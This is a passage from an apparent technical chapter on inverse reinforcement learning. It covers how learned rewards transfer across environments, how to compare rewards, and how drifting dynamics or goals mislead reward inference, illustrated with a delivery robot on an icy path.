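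V\*(R, T) is the best value achievable in environment T if R is the true reward, V(π, R, T) is the value of policy π in T under R, and E averages over the rewards the learner considers possible. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest expected loss. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where this smallest expected loss is largest.

Suppose the learner has watched the operator at p = 0.5 and thinks two rewards are equally likely, one with m = 10 and c = 2.803 and the other with m = 20 and c = 7.803. Both predict the long path on 90 per cent of trips at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, the short path is better under both rewards, so the learner would lose nothing by choosing the wrong one. At p = 0.35, the long path is better by 0.7 under the first reward, and the short path is better by 0.8 under the second. The short path is the safer choice there, but it still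 has an expected loss of 0.35. The rule therefore ranks a demonstration at p = 0.35 above one at p = 0.1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that the rule usually avoids environments where no policy can reach the goal, because every policy does equally badly there and the expected loss is close to zero. They also show that if the expected loss is zero in every available environment, the average of the candidate rewards produces optimal behaviour in all those environments.

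### Choosing by information gain

Villin and Dimitrakakis later worked with Schlaginhaufen, Kamgarpour and two others on *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which develops a method with a guarantee on the number of demonstrations. The learner picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would give it the most new information.

The method assumes a soft-optimal expert and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment P, a matrix H_P measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a small change in each weight. If a change would have no effect, demonstrations in P can't reveal anything about it. Adding up these matrices for all the demonstrations so far gives the accumulated information H. The information gain is

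g(P) = ‖H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2)‖, where the bars denote the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

The gain is large when behaviour in P depends on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

For the robot, the formula reduces to q(1 − q) times the variance of the learner's estimate of the log odds, where q is the operator's probability of taking the long path. Suppose the learner has watched 100 trips at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.45, and its estimates are right. The table gives the gain from one more trip.

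| Slip probability for the next trip | Standard error of the estimated log odds | q(1 − q) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.12 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

The learner is most uncertain about the dry path, but an operator there nearly always takes the short way, so one trip gives little information about the strength of the preference. On very slippery ice, the operator nearly always takes the long way. The best choice is p = 0.1, where the learner's prediction is poor and the operator's choice still varies. After 100 trips there, the gain from another trip would fall to about 0.01.

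The learner needs to know the reward to calculate q, and the reward is what it is trying to find. The method therefore has two phases:

1. In the warm-up phase, take the available environments in turn until the estimate of the reward is reliable enough to predict the gains.
2. In the active phase, calculate the gain for every environment, ask for demonstrations in the one with the largest gain, update the reward and repeat.

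After the warm-up, the loss in an environment is at most a constant times its information gain times the squared error of the reward estimate. Each active round reduces the largest gain, and this leads to a bound on the loss in any environment P, including ones where the expert never demonstrated. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

d⋆ d_U / (nm) + g_⊥(P) B².

In this formula, m is the number of demonstrations per round and n is the number of rounds. d_U is the number of independent parts of the reward that the available environments can reveal, and d⋆ is a similar count that also allows for noise in the demonstrations. The first term shrinks in proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The number of available environments doesn't affect this term, only the length of the warm-up.

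The second term can be reduced only by adding a different environment to the list, not by collecting more demonstrations in the available ones. B limits the size of the reward weights, and g_⊥(P) measures how much behaviour in P depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. For example, if the operator can demonstrate only at p = 0.5, g_⊥ is about 60 times larger for a target with p = 0.1 than for one with p = 0.45.

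### What the tests found

Villin and colleagues generated random problems with 20 states and five actions. The learner could choose among ten environments and received 100 demonstrations in total. The researchers then optimised for the learned reward in each of 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the largest loss. In the "uniformly diverse" training sets, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments were much more unusual than others. The table gives the worst loss multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

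| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Environments taken in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, using several environments mattered far more than how the learner picked them. Active selection had a clear advantage only when some environments were more informative than others. Someone with a few equally varied environments can therefore use them in turn with little disadvantage.

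The warm-up, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse. Calculating its proper length requires knowing the true reward, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the demonstrations. They suggest the active rule may do well without a warm-up because it naturally begins with environments that reveal something new.

A copied policy beat a reward learned in one environment on both kinds of training set, which seems to contradict the main argument for learning rewards. The likely explanation is that planning with a wrong reward can be worse than not planning. For example, two shaped rewards fitted the operator's behaviour, but after the ice was salted, one gave the robot a better policy than copying did, while the other rewarded it for landing in the ditch and gave it a worse one. A learner with one environment may therefore do better or worse than the copy, depending on which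 reward it returns. Recording the worst result in 1,000 environments makes bad cases count heavily. Actions also had random outcomes in the unseen environments, unlike in the training environments.

The worst loss from copying was still over 50 per cent larger than that of active selection in one kind of set and five times as large in the other, so copying is not a good alternative. But the result suggests that someone with demonstrations from a single environment should compare the learned reward with simply copying the demonstrations before trusting the reward in other environments.

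In another test, the learner chose among 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking mazes in turn with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good. The expert in these tests was a program, but a person in an unsolvable maze might search for a way out or give up. A learner that expected random wandering would misread either response, so Kleine Buening and colleagues' preference for solvable environments may be safer with people.

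The evidence so far comes from small problems, in which the learner can list every state and knows the transition probabilities of every environment. The reward must also be linear in known features, and the method must solve one planning problem per environment. Villin and colleagues suggest extending it to neural networks by treating the last layer as the weights on the features. They also tried choosing all the environments in advance, for cases where the expert is available only once. This worked well on the random problems, but in the mazes it did worse than choosing environments one at a time.

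### Using data from the target environment

Often nobody can arrange new demonstrations, but there is a log of transitions from the target environment, where the robot will work. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning the reward from the source demonstrations and planning with the target log can be more accurate when the two problems are solved together than when the reward is learned first.

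Their starting point is that a learner rarely solves its source equations exactly. For the robot, the source equation is c = 10p − 2.197. Suppose p is 0.5 but the learner stops its search early, at c = 2.5. The equation is then off by 0.303, an error called the residual. A learner that works in two stages passes the cost of 2.5 to the planner, which treats it as correct. The coupled method keeps the source equation in view while it solves for values in the target environment. In effect, it adds a correction to the target equation:

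corrected target residual = target residual + effect of the source residual on the reward.

Here the correction adds the missing 0.303 and restores the cost to 2.803. In larger problems, it removes the main effect of the source residual and leaves only smaller terms. It can't correct a wrong environment model. If the learner assumes that p is 0.45, solving the source equation exactly gives c = 2.303 and a residual of zero, so the mistake can't be detected from the residual.

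Hao and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. To create the target environment, they changed the clinical dynamics, the discount factor and the amount of randomness. The learner had 2,500 episodes from the source environment and 25,000 from the target. The table gives results at the lowest level of randomness in the target policy.

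| | Two stages | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the value of states | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Squared error in the value of actions | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Value lost by the resulting policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The coupled method predicted the value of states much better, but its policy was less than 2 per cent better. At the other two levels of randomness, the policy was about 4 and 1 per cent better. A policy depends only on how the actions in a state compare, so an error that shifts all their predicted values equally doesn't change which action is chosen. Coupling is therefore most useful to someone who needs to predict how well a policy will do, for example before deciding whether to use it on patients.

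The method also can't determine which of the compatible rewards is true. Hao and colleagues choose one by fixing the reward of a reference action, which here is giving no treatment. If that assumption is wrong, solving the equations more accurately won't correct the error.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Most methods return one reward that fits the demonstrations and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives no indication of how badly things could go. They propose to consider every reward that fits, and to choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest:

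minimise over π, maximise over r: J\*(r) − J(π, r).

J\*(r) is the best total reward achievable in the target environment if r is the true reward, and J(π, r) is what policy π would earn there. The result is a policy and a guaranteed bound on its loss. If the bound is too large, the user knows that the demonstrations are not informative enough for this target.

Suppose the robot will work at p = 0.1, and the learner has perfect data from p = 0.5 and knows that m lies between 0 and 20. A robot that always takes the long path could lose as much as 5.8 per trip compared with the short path (if m is 20), and one that always takes the short path could lose as much as 2.2 compared with the long path (if m is 0). Taking the long path on 27 per cent of trips limits the average loss to 1.6 per trip in either case. If the robot will work at p = 0.45 instead, the long path is better under every candidate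 reward, so always taking it guarantees zero loss even though the learner still doesn't know m.

When the user wants a reward instead of a policy, the same principle selects the reward whose largest distance from any candidate reward is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli note that this reward may not itself fit the demonstrations. Similarly, the point that minimises the largest distance to any point in a crescent can lie in the hollow, outside the crescent.

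The principle is more general than their algorithm, which only estimates how much better one policy is than another. The safest policy for a new environment may be much harder to compute.

Protecting against the worst case also has a drawback when the worst case is unlikely. A second 2025 paper by Lazzati and Metelli, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, proposes planning with the average, or centroid, of a bounded set of compatible rewards. A policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so its average value over all the compatible rewards equals its value under the average reward. The best policy for the average reward therefore also has the smallest average loss.

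If every m from 0 to 20 is equally likely, the average reward has m = 10 and c = 2.803, which happens to be the true reward. The two approaches compare as follows at p = 0.1.

| | Share of trips on the long path | Largest possible loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case loss | 27% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Average reward | 0% | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The average is the better choice if the candidates are about equally plausible and an occasional larger loss is tolerable. Both approaches depend on the limits the user sets. If the user had assumed m was at most 5, both would send the robot along the long path every time, at a true loss of 1.8 per trip.

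### Testing in held-out dynamics

The most direct test of a learned reward is to train a new policy on it in an environment not used in training. Running the old policy there tests only the policy. In a simulated benchmark, the tester knows the true reward and can measure how much of it the new policy loses. Training another policy on the true reward in the same environment also helps, because if that policy fails too, the problem is probably in the planning and not in the learned reward.

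A real expert's true reward is unknown, but the learner can test an inferred reward by using it to predict the expert's behaviour in the new environment and then observing what the expert does. For example, more trips at p = 0.5 would never show that the state-only reward inferred there is wrong, but twenty trips on a dry path usually would, because the learner would expect about ten long trips and see one or two.

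The test environments should therefore differ from the training environments in the ways that the target environment might. Testing a reward in several environments with slip probabilities near 0.5 is nearly the same as repeating one test. The expert also has to understand the test environment, or a correct reward may appear to fail.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Optimising a reward in many environments takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the planner rather than the reward. A tester who knows the true reward can instead compare it with the learned one directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because two very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Three measures account for this in different ways.

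Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first removes the effect of potential shaping by replacing each reward r(s, a, s′) with

r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)],

where A, S and S′ are an action and two states drawn independently from distributions that the tester picks. If someone adds a potential to the reward, the extra terms cancel it up to a constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping, a constant and a positive scale, and 1 if they are exact opposites. The calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities.

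This independence has a drawback. Drawing S′ at random produces transitions that could never happen, such as a robot jumping across a city, and a learned reward may have meaningless values on them. Blake Wulfe and colleagues addressed this in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) with DARD, which makes a similar adjustment but draws the next states from a model of the environment. DARD therefore compares rewards on transitions that are closer to realistic ones, but the result depends on that model.

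In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced STARC, a family of distances between rewards that depend more heavily on the dynamics. One version takes the reward for each action, adds the discounted value of the next state, subtracts the value of the current state, and averages the result over the possible next states. Both values are calculated under a fixed policy. This removes potential shaping and any redistribution of reward between outcomes that leaves the average unchanged. Dividing by the overall size of the result removes the scale, and the two rewards can then be compared using an ordinary distance.

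The robot makes a single decision, so EPIC's adjustment adds the same constant to every outcome. The EPIC distance therefore depends only on how the two rewards correlate over three outcomes: taking the long path, crossing safely and slipping. The table gives these outcomes equal weight and compares the true reward with three learned rewards, all of which fit the operator's behaviour at p = 0.5. The STARC distance ranges from 0 to 1, but here it can only be 0 or 1, because a strictly optimal robot's one choice depends only on which path is better.

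| Learned reward | EPIC | STARC at p = 0.5 | STARC at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch penalty 6, crossing charge 2, detour cost 2.803 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Ditch penalty 4.39, no detour cost | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |
| No ditch penalty, crossing charge 5, detour cost 2.803 | 0.61 | 0 | 1 |

In the source environment, STARC doesn't distinguish the learned rewards from the true one, which is correct if they will be used only there. EPIC detects the differences because it treats the outcomes separately. But a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee the right choice, since a robot that strictly optimizes the second reward goes the wrong way on every trip at p = 0.1.

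A small EPIC distance does limit the possible loss under any dynamics, as long as the transitions used in the comparison cover those the agent will meet. The limit includes a multiplier, which can be large and grows when the agent often meets transitions that the comparison treated as rare. The distance also depends on how the comparison weights transitions. If the comparison gives the long path half the weight and divides the rest between safe crossings and slips in the proportions found at p = 0.1, the distance for the second reward rises from 0.14 to 0.31.

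STARC distances give a tighter guarantee. They bound the worst-case loss from above and below, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, so a small distance means a small loss and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. The guarantee holds only for the dynamics used to calculate the distance, so a tester who wants to know whether a reward will transfer should use the target's transition probabilities, or those of several plausible targets.

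None of these distances depends on the scale of a reward, although scale affects how a soft-optimal agent behaves. If every reward is doubled, all three distances between the original and doubled rewards are zero, but the robot's share of long trips at p = 0.5 rises from 90 to 99 per cent.

A real operator's true reward is not available for comparison. A learner could instead split the demonstrations in half, infer a reward from each half and measure the distance between the two rewards. A large distance would show that the learner needs more data. A small distance would be weak evidence of success if all the demonstrations came from the same environment, because several rewards can fit them equally well, and a method that always chooses among these in the same way can return the same wrong reward twice.

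## Environments that drift over time

A reward can pass tests in several fixed environments and still lead to bad behaviour later, because the robot plans with an outdated environment model. Worn tyres slip more often, a heavy load lengthens the braking distance, a polished floor gives less grip, and a low battery can leave the motors too weak for a ramp. Tyre wear only increases, while payload changes suddenly with each delivery, outdoor grip varies with the weather, and the battery runs down during the day and recovers overnight.

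Whether such a change counts as drift depends partly on what the state includes. If the state records the payload, a heavy load is another state with its own transition probabilities. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, note that the state can even include time, but an agent cannot explore time as it explores the rest of the state. A robot can carry a heavy load again to collect more data, but it can't return to last Tuesday to collect more data about that day's ice.

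### Four changes that can look alike

Suppose the slip probability p on the icy path falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the ice melts. The ditch is 10 worse than the depot, and the operator's true detour cost c is 2.803. A learner that sees a change in its data, or in how well its robot performs, could be facing any of these situations:

- The ice melts after the learner has inferred the reward, so only the robot meets the new conditions.
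- The ice melts while the operator is still giving demonstrations, so the record mixes two environments.
- The ice melts, but the operator doesn't notice at first and goes on avoiding it.
- The ice stays as it was, but the operator's goals change. For example, they may be in more of a hurry and dislike the detour more.

The table shows what the operator's most recent trips would look like.

| | Crossings that end in the ditch | Trips on the long path |
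|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 50% | 90% |
| The ice melts and the operator adapts | 10% | 14% |
| The ice melts and the operator hasn't noticed | 10% | 90% |
| The ice stays and the detour cost rises to 6.80 | 50% | 14% |

A learner that records only the operator's choices can't determine whether the ice has melted or the operator has become more impatient. It also needs data on how the crossings ended.

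Research on continual learning often distinguishes two kinds of drift. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls drift virtual when an agent meets new situations but the best action in each old situation stays the same, and real when the best action in the same situation changes. This distinction doesn't help the learner here, because melting ice and growing impatience both change the best action at the fork, so both are real drift. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, classifies changes by their source and separates changes in rewards from changes in dynamics, which is the distinction an IRL learner needs.

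### What happens to the reward as the ice melts

Suppose the learner correctly inferred c = 2.803 before the thaw. If the robot keeps this reward and its old model, it still takes the long path on 90 per cent of trips, although the operator now takes it on only 14 per cent. The robot earns about 1.4 points less true reward per trip than the operator. Changing p to 0.1 in the model fixes this without new demonstrations.

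A learner that notices the operator's new behaviour might relearn the reward and leave the model alone. It would then calculate

c = 10 × 0.5 − log(0.1415 / 0.8585) = 5 + 1.803 = 6.803.

It attributes the extra crossings to a strong dislike of the detour, because its model still includes the ice. A third possibility is to pool equal numbers of old and new trips and assume that p was 0.5 throughout. In the pooled data, the operator takes the long path on 52 per cent of trips, which gives c = 4.92. The table shows how a soft-optimal robot behaves with each reward.

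| Reward | Detour cost c | Long path when the model has p = 0.5 | Long path when the model has p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned before the thaw | 2.80 | 90% | 14% |
| Relearned after the thaw with the old model | 6.80 | 14% | 0.3% |
| Learned from pooled trips with the old model | 4.92 | 52% | 2.0% |

With the relearned reward and the old model, the robot matches the operator's new behaviour because the two errors cancel. When somebody corrects the model, use of the long path drops to 0.3 per cent. This can look like an improvement, because the short path is better at p = 0.1 and the robot earns slightly more than the operator. When the ice returns, however, the robot crosses on 86 per cent of trips even with a correct model. It lands in the ditch on 43 per cent of trips, compared with 5 per cent for the operator. A test run only in mild weather would not reveal the problem.

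Estimating p from the pooled record doesn't solve it either. The operator crosses far more often after the thaw, so about nine in ten of the recorded crossings come from that period. The pooled slip rate is therefore 14 per cent, well below the average of the two periods' rates, 30 per cent, and the learner infers c = 1.33. It gets the right answer, 2.80, only if it pairs each trip with the slip probability at the time.

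An operator who adapts late causes the opposite error. If the learner correctly sets p to 0.1 while the operator still acts on 0.5, it infers c = 1 − 2.197 = −1.197, as if the operator enjoyed the detour. As the operator gradually realises the ice has gone, the inferred cost rises back to 2.80, although the operator's goals never changed.

### Planning with a model that is going out of date

Lecarpentier and Rachelson studied drift in ordinary planning, where the agent knows the reward. Their planner has a "snapshot", which is a correct model of the environment at the present moment, but it has no forecast of how the environment will change. They assume that the change has a speed limit:

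W₁(p_t, p_u) ≤ L_p |t − u| and |r_t − r_u| ≤ L_r |t − u|, for any two times t and u.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions at the two times. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, so a slip that takes the robot ten metres off course counts for more than a one-metre slip. L_p and L_r limit how fast the transitions and rewards can change.

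If we know how fast an environment can change, we can calculate how long a model of it stays safe to use. Suppose p is 0.1 today and can rise by at most 0.01 a day. Under the true reward, the long path becomes better once p passes 0.28, so a robot that always picks the better path can safely use today's model for 18 days.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson also give a limit on how far the value of a state under a fixed policy can differ between snapshots taken at times t₀ and t:

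|t − t₀| × (L_p + L_r) / (1 − γ).

The limit grows in proportion to the age of the snapshot. But the formula seems too optimistic, because it includes only the effect of a change in the transitions on the immediate reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a good state until it falls into a bad state, where it earns −1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, raising the chance of a fall from 0 to 5 per cent per step cuts the value of the good state from 10 to 3.8. If the distance between the two states is 2, equal to the difference in their rewards, the formula allows a drop of only 1. The bound that Viano and colleagues proved for mismatched dynamics contains an extra factor of 1 / (1 − γ), which accounts for an error that recurs at every step.

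Lecarpentier and Rachelson developed an algorithm called risk-averse tree search for planning under drift. It builds a tree of possible futures and assumes at each future step that the environment has changed in the worst way allowed by the limits on its rate of change. It then takes the action with the best worst-case value, receives a new snapshot of the environment and repeats the search.

They tested the risk-averse planner on a grid where an agent could reach a goal by crossing a bridge to the left or a shorter one to the right, with holes on either side. Every move worked perfectly at first, but one or both bridges became slippery over time. A planner that treated the snapshot as permanent always set off to the right, so it did well when the left bridge became slippery and badly when the right one did. The risk-averse planner set off to the left, and its results varied much less. It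 also had the best average over its worst 5 per cent of runs. On that measure it beat even a planner that knew exactly how the environment would change, because that planner maximised its average over all runs.

The computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps the search looks ahead, which was six in the test. The method also relies on the reward to identify the worst outcome. If it used one of the shaped rewards that fit the operator's behaviour but make the ditch attractive, it would treat reaching the depot safely as an outcome to guard against.

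*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) points out that work on continual reinforcement learning usually represents change as abrupt switches between separate tasks. It instead uses a setting with a fixed reward and a hidden parameter that alters the dynamics gradually, for example along a noisy sine wave, so old conditions can return. For the delivery robot, the hidden parameter could be the ground temperature, and an old model of the frozen path would be worth keeping for the next frost.

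### Goals that change

Another line of research keeps the dynamics fixed and lets the reward change. Arora and Doshi list rewards that vary over time among the open questions of IRL. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, took up the question for mice, whose goals may change as they become tired, full or curious. They write the reward of state s at time t as

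r_t(s) = Σ α_k(t) u_k(s), where the sum runs over a small number of goal maps.

A goal map u_k gives a reward to every place in the maze. One map might reward the water spout and another the way home. The weight α_k(t) determines how much that map matters at time t, and the method assumes that the weights change slowly. Learning a separate reward for each of 25 squares at each of 50 time steps would require 1,250 numbers, but two goal maps and their weights require only 150. The learner adjusts the maps and the weights in turn to make the animals' choices more probable under the soft-optimal formula.

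Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to mice exploring a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. For thirsty mice, it found two reward maps, one for water and one for home. Water was more rewarding at the start of a trip, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For mice that had plenty to drink, it found a map that rewarded exploring in place of the water map. In both groups, it predicted held-out trips much better than two methods with fixed rewards. However, the method needs over a hundred trips and takes a single transition table as input.

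A fixed transition table is reasonable for a maze but would be a mistake for melting ice. Given the operator's trips and a constant p of 0.5, the method would tend to produce an estimated detour penalty that rises from 2.80 towards 6.80. The rise would look like a change in the operator's preferences, even though the weather caused it.

In the mouse study, the animals were also still learning the maze during their early trips. Ashwood and colleagues selected similar trips for analysis, which happened to exclude roughly the first 25 from each mouse. They welcomed this because they did not want to study learning. Excluding trips could also work for an operator who adapts late, as long as somebody knows when the ice melted and can do without the trips that followed.

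Later methods make different assumptions about how goals change:

- *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) has animals switch between separate goals instead of blending them smoothly.
- Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, also let choices and rewards depend on what the animal did before. Their model explained animal behaviour better than models without this memory.
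- *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a changing reward makes IRL more ambiguous, because many rewards can fit at every time step. Its algorithm looks for the explanation with the fewest switches.
- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses a learner that tracks a reward with sudden jumps. The learner keeps the size of its updates constant. If the updates shrank over time, it would respond more and more slowly to new data.

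Any of these methods that used the old slip probability would have to attribute the thaw's effect on behavior to a change of goals. The search for the fewest switches would find a single switch in the detour penalty, which would look neat and convincing but be wrong.

### Learning a series of tasks

Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered a robot that learns one task after another from its owner, such as loading a dishwasher and then setting a table. The tasks have different rewards, but dropping a glass is bad in both. Their method writes the reward weights for each task as

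θ = Ls,

where L is a set of reward components shared by all the tasks, and s gives the amount of each component in this one. For each new task, the learner runs maximum-entropy IRL, finds a short list of components that reproduces the result, and then improves the shared components.

They tested the method on 100 tasks in a grid of coloured objects and on 100 simulated drivers with different preferences. After enough tasks, it learned more accurate rewards than maximum-entropy IRL, which treated each task separately. Learning later tasks also improved the rewards for earlier ones. Sharing information between tasks increased the average learning time on the grid only slightly, from 16.6 to 17.1 seconds per task.

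Sharing components could help a delivery robot that works for several operators, who probably all dislike the ditch but disagree about the detour. It doesn't solve the problem of drift, because Mendez and colleagues assume that the learner knows when each task begins and is given its transition probabilities. In a drifting environment, the learner has to find out for itself when the transition probabilities have changed and what they are now.

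No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of gradual drift on a learned reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* comes close by testing many different dynamics, but each environment stays fixed during the demonstrations, and the learner knows its transition probabilities. A direct test would hold the expert's goals constant while the dynamics drift, and compare rewards learned with an old model and an updated one. Until someone runs this test, the case for first updating the model rests on calculations like those for the melting ice.

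### Keeping the model and the reward up to date

Those calculations suggest the following procedure:

1. Record when each demonstration took place and under what conditions.
2. Compare the model's prediction for each step with what actually happened.
3. If the predictions get worse, update the model and keep the reward.
4. Check whether the old reward and the new model explain the expert's recent choices. Relearn the reward only if they don't.

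The conditions of each demonstration, such as the time, temperature, payload, battery voltage and tyre age, take little space to store but are hard to reconstruct later. With these records, the learner can give each demonstration its own environment model. Maximum margin planning, which Nathan Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006, already has this form. As Arora and Doshi explain, each demonstration has its own MDP. The transition probabilities can differ between MDPs, but all of them share one reward. The records don't help if they omit the condition that matters, for example if the temperature is measured in the sun but the ice is in the shade.

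A learner can detect changes in the environment by monitoring its one-step prediction errors, which depend only on the dynamics and so aren't distorted by changes in the operator's goals. The difficulty is choosing how much evidence to require before raising an alarm. Suppose the learner checks crossings in batches of ten, where the old model predicts five slips, and raises an alarm if a batch has at most one slip. While p is still 0.5, about 1 per cent of batches cause a false alarm. Once p has fallen to 0.1, 74 per cent of batches raise the alarm. If the learner also raises it for two slips, it catches the change in 93 per cent of batches, but false alarms rise to 5 per cent.

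The robot's caution slows this down because, with the old model, it crosses on only one trip in ten, so each batch of ten crossings takes about 100 trips. A change for the worse shows up sooner. A robot whose model sets p at 0.1 needs about 12 trips to collect ten crossings, but if p has risen to 0.5, about five of those crossings will end in the ditch.

A robot that strictly maximises reward under the old model would never cross the ice, so it would never discover the thaw. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) deals with the general problem that a component can change without altering anything the robot experiences under its current policy. The robot therefore has to take deliberate test actions to detect the change. Ten test crossings would cause about one slip if the ice had melted and five if it hadn't. New demonstrations, when available, are an easier source of evidence, since 100 trips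 by an operator who knows about the thaw would include about 86 crossings.

**Updating the model** usually takes less work than building the first one, because only a few parameters may have changed. The learner still has to decide how much old data to keep. A common choice is a sliding window, which uses only the most recent transitions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) describes earlier versions for small problems with a finite list of states, and develops a similar approach for problems with continuous states. The table gives the error in the estimate of p when its true value is 0.3, assuming that p falls by 0.001 with each crossing.

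| Crossings in the window | Error from out-of-date crossings | Random error | Combined error in p | Resulting error in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 75 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

A short window contains too few crossings, and a long one contains too many from when the path was icier. The best length depends on how fast the conditions drift, which the learner may not know. After an abrupt change, such as new tyres, it is better to discard the earlier data. Where conditions alternate, the learner can store a model for each and switch between them. Lecarpentier and Rachelson cite several methods that do this.

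**Checking the reward.** With p updated to 0.1, the old reward predicts about three long trips in the operator's next 20. If the operator takes about three, there is no reason to change the reward. If the operator takes 18, the learner should first find out whether the operator knows the ice has melted. Telling them and watching another 20 trips is easier than learning a new reward, which takes more demonstrations and another round of planning.

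If an operator who understands the conditions still behaves unexpectedly, their goals may have changed, or the old reward may have been wrong. For example, the state-only reward with no detour penalty fitted the operator perfectly at p = 0.5, but it predicts 12 long trips out of 20 at p = 0.1. The old demonstrations are misleading if the goals have changed, but if the old reward was wrong, the learner needs them, because the old and new trips together can determine both the ditch penalty and the detour penalty.

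The check can also miss a real change. Suppose the operator's detour cost has risen to 4.80, but they think p has fallen only to 0.3. They will take the long path on 14 per cent of trips, exactly as the old reward and the correct model predict.

### When past variation helps

Drift can mislead a learner that ignores it, but it can also provide the variety that a single fixed environment lacks. Behavior in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify a reward, and the same icy path in January and March may count as two. Gradual change can also work. If the operator makes 200 trips, spread evenly over five slip probabilities from 0.5 down to 0.1, and the learner knows the slip probability for each trip, it can estimate the ditch penalty with a standard error of 1.4 and the detour cost with a standard error of 0.45. A planned experiment with 100 trips at each extreme would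 do only slightly better, with standard errors of 1.1 and 0.4.

As with two fixed environments, the conditions have to differ enough, the learner has to know the dynamics in each period, and the operator has to adjust as the dynamics change. The operator's goals also must not drift in step with the environment. Suppose their detour cost rises steadily from 2.80 to 4.80 as p falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A fixed reward with a ditch penalty of 15 and a detour cost of 5.30 predicts the same choices at every stage of the thaw, so the learner could not detect the change in goals from any number of trips during the thaw. It could detect the change at the next frost. If the detour cost stays at 4.80 when p returns to 0.5, the operator will take the long path on 55 per cent of trips, while the fixed reward predicts 90 per cent. Recurring conditions such as frost are therefore more useful to the learner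 than a one-way change such as wear.
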